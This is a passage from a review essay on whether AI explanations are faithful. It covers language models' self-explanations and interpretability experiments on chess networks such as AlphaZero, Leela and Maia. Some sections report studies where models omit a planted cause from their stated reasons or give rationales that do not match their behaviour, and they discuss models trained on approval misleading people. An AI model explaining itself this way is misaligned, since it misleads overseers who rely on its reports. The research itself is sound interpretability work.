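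An explanation might help only because it contains sensible thoughts about heart disease. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but the advantage is small. Even in the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, the gain was 31.7% with the other models' explanations and 35.9% with the models' own, so explanations written without access to a model's workings provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit.

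Explanations could also mislead predictors. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but repeated runs of two models showed that this inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

Training may strengthen the link between explanations and behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, and trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. This training also altered the model's answers, so some of the recorded explanations no longer matched them. The researchers never updated the explanations, but they penalised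 the model for moving far from its original answers.

Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though one would expect it to learn the outdated explanations. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in Reddit stories and 63% for saying whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also taught the model to answer nonsense questions without teaching it to explain those answers, and it still described the effect of the hint correctly 90.5% of the time.

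They also copied activations from the model's run on one question into its run on another. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation by a similar amount, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is some of the best evidence that a model's explanation can draw on the same calculation as its answer. But the task was very narrow. The model only had to predict the effect of one known kind of cue, which is much easier than finding the reason for a chess move among everything on the board.

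### Misleading words and hidden causes

Other experiments from 2026 give less reason for trust. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four leading models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. At each step the models rated their own discomfort from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to neutral. The tool did nothing to help with the task, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. Yet the models' discomfort ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in every model. Two of the models continued to report relief even after being told to ignore such language.

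The task stayed the same throughout, but the description might have changed something in the models' internal state that the ratings then reflected accurately. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because the patient expects it to. Either way, the ratings didn't show how the task was going. They also described a state rather than giving reasons for an answer, so they are only indirect evidence against the kind of explanation that Mayne and colleagues tested.

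In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a cause for small language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often because of the sentence. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. The models left out the real cause much as the stocking buyers did.

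The calculation that produces an explanation may draw on a cause that the explanation omits, so Eftekharizadeh looked for traces of the expert's opinion in that calculation. Researchers often treat certain results as proof that a network uses some piece of information, such as being able to read it from the activations or to change the output by editing them. Eftekharizadeh argues that each such result needs a control that repeats the procedure without the information, and that only the effect beyond the control's counts as evidence.

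In one model, a direction in the activations identified almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and editing the activations along it changed the explanation calculation. As a control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction by the same method. This direction held no information about which option the expert had named, but it still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. A simpler control would not have revealed this, because a random direction matched to the network's typical activations had a clearly smaller effect than the original one. One other model passed the test on a single measure, but its real and control edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh's verdict on the failures is "not established", because the expert's opinion might have affected the explanations by a route that the experiment didn't cover.

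This standard also applies to more encouraging results. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89, which could partly reflect places in the network where any edit disturbs every output. The correlation of 0.53 in their comparison model suggests that this effect explains some of the result, though probably not all. Self-explanations seem most useful when the causes are features anyone would think to mention, such as a patient's age, and least useful when nobody would offer the cause as a reason.

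### Explanations in terms of beliefs and aims

Zerilli argues that people can often judge a system's decisions without knowing what happened inside it. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is enough if it is short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the system will do. This builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Zerilli points out that people accept such explanations from each other all the time. When a town council bans tall buildings, it says that it wants to protect recreation areas and believes the ban will do so. Residents can then argue about whether this is a good reason without asking for scans of the councillors' brains.

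One of Zerilli's examples is a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but used snow in the background as a sign of a wolf. The explanation "It believes that snow means wolf" leaves out almost everything about the network, but it lets people predict the network's mistakes and gives them enough reason to reject its answers.

Zerilli is right that a faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete, and the requirement that it predict behaviour is a good one, close to what Mayne and colleagues measured. But one explanation in their results has the form Zerilli recommends and fails this requirement. They asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped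 the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Only this second case revealed that the stated principle was not the real reason for the first answer.

The choice of test cases therefore matters a great deal. Zerilli discusses a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both correlated with race. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but Zerilli thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. But it would predict them only while race and criminal history were correlated, and would fail for a defendant from a heavily policed group who had no record. Similarly, "no pawn can attack the knight" might predict the chess network's moves quite well until someone tried a position with no rook on a8.

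Zerilli also assumes that machine-learning systems aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so people can take their reasons at face value. The assumption is reasonable for the programs Zerilli had in mind, which sort cases into categories and leave the explaining to people or other software. It is less safe for a language model that writes its own explanations after being trained on people's approval. A human simulator could mislead people without any motive to deceive them, because training rewarded the answers they expected.

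Superhuman play fits one of the exceptions Zerilli allows. A medical program might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This pattern makes sense only to someone who knows that doctors treat these patients more aggressively, and for some patterns nobody has the knowledge needed to make sense of them. Zerilli says that a chess program's move is justified if it ranks above all the alternatives, but that only someone who knows what competent chess looks like can fully understand this justification. The professionals who watched AlphaGo play move 37 knew what competent Go looked like, but an explanation in terms of the program's beliefs and aims would not have helped them judge the move.

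## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero can't state a reason for its moves, but its network might still represent the concepts human players use to explain theirs, such as an exposed king or an attacked queen. McGrath and colleagues, whose team included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network's activations for these concepts. Other researchers had already found human concepts in networks that classify images or process language, but those networks had learned from material that people produced, while AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

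### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function c that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Having both is usually an advantage because one attacks along the light diagonals and the other along the dark ones. Other concepts return a score, such as how much more freely one side's pieces can move than the other's. The researchers took some concepts from the evaluation terms of an older engine, Stockfish 8, and programmed 116 more, including pins, forks and various pawn formations.

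They then picked 100,000 human games at random from a database, removed duplicate positions, and recorded each concept's value and AlphaZero's activations for the positions that remained. Each of the network's twenty blocks produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square of the board. A probe for one concept and one block learned from 50,000 to 100,000 positions. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products:

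g(z) = w·z + b,

where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and anything above ½ counts as yes. Training chooses the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁,

where N is the number of positions and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the network. AlphaZero's own weights don't change during any of this.

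The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing earns 0 and 90% accuracy earns 0.8. For other concepts it is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always answers with the average value c̄. They repeated the procedure for every block and for many saved versions of the network from a run of a million training steps. For each concept this gave a map of when in training it became readable, and where in the network.

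A high score means little without a baseline. For example, a probe could detect the bishop pair without using the network. The network's input contains a 1 for every square on which the player has a bishop, so the probe could give those 64 numbers a weight of 1 each and set b to −1.5. Its total would then be positive only when the player had two bishops, which almost always stand on squares of different colours. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. As a third baseline, they replaced the concept with random values, and those probes scored zero everywhere.

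Whether a player can capture the enemy queen depends on which pieces stand in between, and a weighted sum of piece locations can't represent that. If a probe reads this concept much better from block 8 than from the input, the network has done most of the computation needed to detect it. The network makes the information easier to extract, much as decrypting a message does, but it can't add any, since the input already describes the position completely.

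### What became readable

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically increased over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth block predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Probes also detected with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network represents at least some consequences of moves not yet played. Scores were often lower for concepts involving pawns, a few of which could hardly be read anywhere in the network.

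McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all twelve positions where the probe overrated White's position, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

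The researchers also worked in the other direction, predicting the network's value output from human concepts. When they used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the best-fitting weights approached the usual textbook values (1, 3, 3, 5 and 9) after about 128,000 training steps. Material, meaning the worth of the pieces on the board, began to matter early in training, while king safety and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The piece weights are weaker evidence about AlphaZero than they appear, because an extra queen usually wins, so any accurate prediction of results would presumably produce similar weights, however it was made.

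Kramnik's judgement of the games supports the same order of learning. Before seeing the other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. In his view, the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same network because DeepMind has not released its weights. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), Hammersborg and Strümke applied the method to Leela networks with the same design as AlphaZero. They tested eight concepts at twelve stages of training, with random labels as a control, and got results very similar to the original study's. The networks first represented whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards whether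 either queen was under attack.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a 2026 study of a newer Leela network, started from the network's activations instead of a list of concepts. The researchers broke the network's calculations into simpler features, guessed what each one responded to, and tested some of the guesses against the rules of chess. One feature was active only on enemy knights. Another seemed to respond to squares from which the enemy queen threatened checkmate. That description was right for 67% of the feature's activations, but the feature responded to only 10% of such threats. This test is more demanding than measuring a probe's accuracy because it can reveal that a feature covers only part of the concept people name it after.

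Much of AlphaZero's network has no explanation of this kind. McGrath and colleagues also split each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in total, without using any human concepts. They could interpret some of the early ones, including one that seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later blocks remained unexplained. Those blocks may mainly choose between moves, or they may compute things players have no word for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

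### Concepts that fade

Stockfish has a score for threats, which combines attacks on various pieces, weighted by how serious its programmers considered them. As AlphaZero improved, this score became easier to read from its network and then harder again. In the fully trained network, it was easiest to read in an early block and much harder in later ones. Some measures of material behaved the same way.

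The score for threats may be low because the network uses the information early on and then discards it, or because it stores the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. It may also be low because AlphaZero weighs threats differently from Stockfish 8, a weaker engine, in which case AlphaZero's weighting might be more accurate. A difference in weighting is plausible because simpler facts, such as whether a player can take the enemy queen, could still be recovered.

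*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general decline in a different network, Google DeepMind's searchless chess network. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, this 270-million-weight network learned from 10 million games annotated by Stockfish 16, not from playing against itself. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight). In layers 2 to 5 of the network's 18, the probes were right about 70% to 85% of the time. By layer 15, their accuracy had fallen to between 50% (chance) and 65%.

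Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the network had only memorised familiar patterns. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so knowledge of standard openings doesn't help. Expert players chose and labelled 240 positions from such games, 40 for each theme. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding.

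The data don't establish this. The probes' accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the theme and method, and most remained well above chance. A probe can also fail on unfamiliar positions because of what the probe learned, even if the network represents the theme equally well in both kinds of chess. Lomasov and colleagues trained some probes on Chess960 alone, and these were often even less accurate. But 240 positions are very few for a probe with over a thousand weights, so poor results were likely whatever the network represented. The network's play is better evidence, because it drops from grandmaster strength to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which suggests that its skill depends heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces.

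The decline in probe scores in deeper layers is also hard to interpret. The paper reports no baseline from the raw input or from an untrained network, so the good early scores may partly reflect how close those layers are to the board input. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the network has lost the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites language research in which a more flexible probe recovered grammatical structure better than simple ones. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, but it did worse than the others even in early layers, probably because it had too few examples.

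In AlphaZero, by contrast, many concepts stayed readable through the later blocks. The two networks differ in design and training, and they were tested for different concepts, so nobody can yet say which of these explains the difference. It is too early to conclude that engines in general become less human in their later layers.

### Four networks and two replies

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times with the same method but different random starting weights, to find out whether it always arrives at the same preferences. They compared the networks' policies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black can reply by bringing out the other knight (the Berlin defence) or by moving a pawn to a6 to challenge the bishop. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good, although for years they thought the Berlin slightly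 worse.

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two networks strongly prefer one move and two strongly prefer the other. The figures come from the policy alone, and search could change the final choice. Training probably amplifies small early differences, because the search favours moves that the policy already prefers and the network then learns from the search.

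A fact about the position, such as the knight's attack on White's central pawn, may explain why the Berlin is a good move. It doesn't explain why the second network prefers the Berlin to the pawn move, because the same fact held for the first network, which preferred the pawn move. The networks differ because of their random starting weights and the games that followed from them. A fluent explanation of why the Berlin is better would be plausible, but probably neither correct nor faithful.

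When McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way as in the first, yet they found many disagreements between networks about which move to play. A list of the human concepts in a network therefore isn't enough to explain its choice. These disagreements were in openings where people see little difference between the moves, so they don't show that engines' preferences are generally arbitrary. Where one move wins and the others lose, well-trained networks should mostly agree.

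### Whether the engine uses what a probe can read

The usual objection to probes is that the probe itself may have learned the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. They propose training the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, which it can only learn by itself, and reporting

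selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 90% on the real task but also 85% on arbitrary labels would show very little about the network. This is a weak objection to the AlphaZero study, because its probes were simple and sparse, failed on random values, and often did much better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

A probe may also have found something that merely accompanies the concept. A network might represent that the enemy queen is far from its defenders, and this would predict quite well whether the queen can be captured. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that changing one concept in a position usually changes others. If a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king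 in check.

Even if a probe could read the right concept perfectly from a network's activations, that wouldn't show that the concept affects the network's choices. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information such as parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much removing it worsened the predictions. Researchers have since made similar interventions inside chess networks.

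The clearest example in chess is Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts, including attacks on individual pieces, were about 96% accurate at every setting. But Maia-2 chose the best move only 14% of the time in the lowest range of ratings, compared with 89% in the highest. At settings too low for it to find the best move, 94% of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for instance by leaving an attacked piece where it was.

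A commentator with access to those probes could truthfully report that the network represents the attack on its knight, but would be wrong to give this as a reason for the move. The size of the gap isn't typical, because Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the network's move changes. Maia-2 also differs from AlphaZero in that it learned from human games and has to imitate human mistakes. The information was still useful to Maia-2, since retraining only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, raised the share of best moves in the lowest range to 83%.

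Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether an AlphaZero-style program represents and uses concepts from Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain across the board. Two stones form a "bridge" when two empty cells each connect them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. As a control for their probes, the researchers scrambled the boards, keeping all the information but destroying the patterns. They also built positions in which the program would lose unless it completed the bridge. By the end of training, it passed these tests for the bridge and for every other concept that helps a player connect. Its play began to improve before the probe results did, apparently because the search found the patterns first and the network then learned to reproduce its choices.

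This is better evidence of use than a probe alone can provide, but a program could also pass every test just by blocking an opponent who is about to win. To show that the program understands the bridge, an experimenter would need to remove the reason for its move and see whether its choice changes, for example by filling one of the two cells in advance or connecting the stones by another route. Lovering and colleagues didn't run such a comparison or check whether failing to represent a bridge on a given board led to a mistake there.

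The program's play only partly reflected one human concept. Some empty cells in Hex are "dead", meaning that a stone there can't affect the result, and players learn not to waste moves on them. Probes detected this concept less well than the others, and the program still played in dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. Its training rewarded only winning, so a wasted move in a won position didn't reduce its reward.

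## How a chess network computes its move

A probe can't show that a network uses what it represents, so researchers also run causal interventions. They change one quantity inside the network, let the rest of the calculation run as usual, and compare the new move probabilities with the old ones. If the chosen move becomes much less likely, the choice depended on that quantity. If little changes, either the quantity didn't matter or another part of the network compensated for the change. Since 2024, several groups have tried this on networks from Leela Chess Zero, mostly on the policy output without search.

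### Swapping activations between two positions

Leela's recent networks are transformers, the design that language models also use. The network in the earliest of these experiments stores a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, components called attention heads carry information from one square's list to another's, and a feed-forward part then processes each list separately. At the end, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

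Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this layout to search the network for moves not yet played. In one position, White can give up a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move is good only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, it should store information about the rook move, and the researchers guessed that this information would be on h4.

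To check, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered which move was best. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would probably miss the difference. They then ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations of one square at one layer from the changed version into the run on the original, a technique called activation patching.

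They measured the effect of each patch in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.88, for example, takes a move from 50% to 13%. The test covered about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. At layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Excluding that square, the altered square and the target of the immediate move, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

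The researchers also found a route by which information about the follow-up move reaches the choice of first move. One attention head in a late layer often links the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between, including 22 heads for knights and 29 for rooks. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe predicted the square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

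This is strong evidence that the network represents its own future moves and uses them, at least in these puzzles. But the puzzles were hard ones that Leela had solved, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the exact procedure the network follows.

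In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The fourth seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, and the results varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good moves a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the square of the follow-up in one line often made the network favour the other line, which suggests that it looks ahead along both. This doesn't show that the network compares the lines in any elaborate way, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering one automatically raises the others.

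### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A network can look ahead correctly and still play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek showed this on the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They switched off every layer after a chosen one and passed the activations straight to the policy output, which shows the move the network would rank first if it stopped there. Stopping early usually makes it play much worse. In a tournament among these shortened versions, the one missing only its last layer was rated 1670, while the full network was rated 2268. Yet for many puzzles that the full network got wrong, an earlier layer had ranked the correct move first.

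In one of these "forgotten" puzzles, the player can force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen. The queen sacrifice had a probability of 88.3% after the third-last layer, 30.6% one layer later, and 5.8% in the final output, behind a quiet queen move with 37.0%. In another puzzle, the probability of a rook sacrifice that wins the enemy queen peaked at 82.7% and ended at 31.6%, behind a king move. The network's value output, applied to the position after each move, gave the rook sacrifice a 99.5% chance of winning and the king move 0.9%.

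Such cases aren't rare. Using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. In the queen sacrifice example, cutting the single link between the follow-up square and the first move's square reduced that move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

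They suspected that a preference for safety was responsible, since 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To measure this preference, they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after m − c before m),

where π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, and c is one of Stockfish 8's scores, such as the safety of the player's king. Early and middle layers put more weight on attacking, while late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then shifted the activations at the second-last layer in a direction that made the network care less about those threats. It now solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

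The experiment shows that the preference contributes to the failures, but the shift may do more than undo the override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle answers are often sacrifices, so making the network play more boldly would help with many of them, whatever caused the original failure. The network gained 519 puzzles with the shift and lost 129 that it had previously solved.

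Sandmann and colleagues took the search that Leela uses to produce its training targets and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training method does not directly cause the failure. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. It seems to favor cautious moves because they work well in ordinary games. The complete engine finds the solutions when given enough search.

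Someone who had traced the look-ahead behind the queen sacrifice would have correctly described the position and a real process in the network, but would still have predicted the wrong move.

### Breaking the network into readable features

The experiments so far tested mechanisms that the researchers already had in mind. Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to trace whatever leads to a given move in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They used a newer Leela network with 1,024 activations per square. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, so they trained a more readable substitute for the feed-forward part of each layer:

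z = TopK(W_E·x + b_E), ŷ = W_D·z + b_D.

Here x is the input for one square and z is a list of 16,384 feature values. TopK keeps the 30 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ŷ is the sum of what those 30 features contribute. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b until ŷ is close to the output of the original part. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something specific.

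A similar substitute replaces attention. Each of its features collects a single number from the other squares, so a reader can see which square the information came from. Methods for language models often don't replace attention. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a leading method that keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why information moved.

Three chess players, rated roughly 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored how consistent the features' activations looked on a scale of 1 to 5. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's neurons. The players also judged the features to be more complex than the neurons, though still fairly simple. The complexity scores were 2.25 for the feed-forward features, 2.54 for the attention features and 1.45 for the neurons.

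The researchers tested the labels of 21 features against the rules of chess. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its label, and recall is the share of the cases that fit the label in which the feature is active.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture an enemy piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
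| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square that the likeliest move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The labels fit simple facts about pieces very well and tactics less well. Low recall often means the label is too broad. For example, the feature for checks that win a rook or queen probably responds to some narrower kind of these checks that nobody has managed to describe. The researchers selected the 21 features from about 490,000 in the network, so their average precision can't be taken as typical.

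To explain a particular move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn, record how much the move's probability changes, and keep the 200 features with the largest effects. They then remove each of these again and draw a link to any later features among them that change by more than 10%. Finally, they group features with similar meanings by hand. The resulting diagram, which they call a reasoning pathway, runs from facts about the board to the move.

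### A missed checkmate

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The failure is unusual, since the network finds 99.6% of mates in one.

Much of the network's pathway for the checkmate matches what a chess teacher would point out. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7, and three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of the mate only modestly, from 28.8% to 23.4%, perhaps because similar features in other layers do the same job. When the researchers pushed the three features well past zero in the opposite direction, the probability fell to 0.7%.

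Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because a knight on g7 is in the way, so a feature for squares that an enemy rook covers was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, cut the probability of the mate to 9.3%. The network therefore represents why the mate works, and lowers the mate's probability when that reason appears to be gone.

White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, lowered the probability the network gave to the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature that registers this pawn, that probability rose to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board instead raised it to 91.7%.

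Their explanation is that the network misses the win because it overvalues defence, and the pawn makes White's position look secure. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and without the pawn, the feature for queen exchanges weakened by 37%, as if the queen now needed to move. A feature for possible checks by an enemy rook or queen also shifted from g2 to g7, which seemed to make the network less likely to choose the pawn capture there.

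The evidence that the pawn is responsible is excellent, but there is little evidence for the rest of the explanation. To test the link through queen exchanges, the researchers reduced the queen-exchange feature by 200%, more than five times as much as it changes when the pawn feature is removed. This raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for the pawn feature. Copying the threatened check to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. These links may be part of the cause, and many small effects could add up, but most of the pawn's influence remains unexplained.

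So "the network hesitated because of the pawn on g2" is a faithful explanation, and it predicts what happens when the pawn is removed. But a student couldn't learn any chess from it, because the pawn gives a player no reason to hesitate.

### How far a pathway goes

A single position has up to 57,600 feature activations, because 30 features of each kind are active on every square in every layer. A pathway keeps 200 of these activations. The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in each part's output, but in the worst parts they still miss a good deal of the original calculation. The pathway also explains only the policy's probability for a move, while the engine that people play against adds search.

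*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that diagrams of this type also fall short of a full explanation, which would be a procedure that someone could run in place of the network. A diagram of influences can't produce the output without the original model. Likewise, nobody could calculate the figure of 28.8% from the diagram of Leela's pathways.

There is also no list of a network's true components to compare the features with. In chess, we can use the rules to check whether an activation fits its label, but not whether the network really computes with those features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose neurons are specialised from the start, so that features can be checked against them. The kind of substitute that Lin and colleagues used for the feed-forward parts recovered those neurons considerably better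 than a common alternative.

A reader of a pathway must also be good at chess. Lin and colleagues report that language models still can't label the features reliably, so people have to label them. In one position, the only move that keeps White's advantage is a knight sacrifice on e5, and the network gave it the highest probability, 42.7%. Their best annotator, rated over 2100, might have missed it and played a natural bishop move. Judging by the pathway, the sacrifice opens a file for a rook and prepares a queen attack, which an expert can check on the board. But some features already have no useful label, and a pathway will contain such a feature wherever the network relies on something no reader has a concept for.

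Readable features seem to extend beyond hand-picked examples. Monroe and colleagues trained a similar substitute with 8,192 features on Maia-3, which imitates human players as Maia-2 does. They annotated the first 20 features in each layer, which are close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary, and found most of them easy to interpret. This is encouraging for single features, but it is little evidence about whether the explanation connecting them is right.

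Lin and colleagues worked through only five positions, and they did not test their interpretations of the other four with further interventions. Their broader measurements describe the shape of pathways but not what the pathways mean. For the two likeliest moves in a position, the top 100 features overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to compute its support for each move largely separately. If so, the reason it chooses one move over another, which is what a player usually wants to know, may not be located in any single part of the network.

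A mechanism found under one condition can also matter less under another. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating that Maia-3 receives as an input from 700 to 2500 and kept the weights fixed. Litman removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that affected a move, weighted by the size of their effects. For forks of king and queen, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network as the rating rose, with knight forks shifting most. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout. Two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks and accounted for about 30% of the total effect at 2500. An explanation based on the network playing as a beginner would have missed most of their contribution. The average also moved deeper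 for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so the change doesn't just reflect growing confidence in good moves.

### Whether looking ahead is comprehension

If comprehension means using reasons, Leela's network has some comprehension. It favours the knight sacrifice on g6 partly because the rook can then give mate on h4, and it favours the sacrifice less when an experimenter disturbs the information about that mate.

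Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For instance, the attention head that links future moves to the present one responds only to certain arrangements of squares. But chess masters also rely on patterns, and a pattern that registers whether the follow-up works serves part of the function of a reason. How far this sensitivity extends matters more. In the network, it fades after a few moves and depends on details, such as where the opponent's reply lands, that a person who understood the combination would ignore.

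The forgotten puzzles point to a different limit. A player who has seen a forced checkmate knows that it ends the game, so their own king's safety no longer matters. The network can look ahead to the checkmate, but a general preference for safety sometimes outweighs the result when it chooses a move.

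## What the defeats of superhuman Go programs show about their understanding

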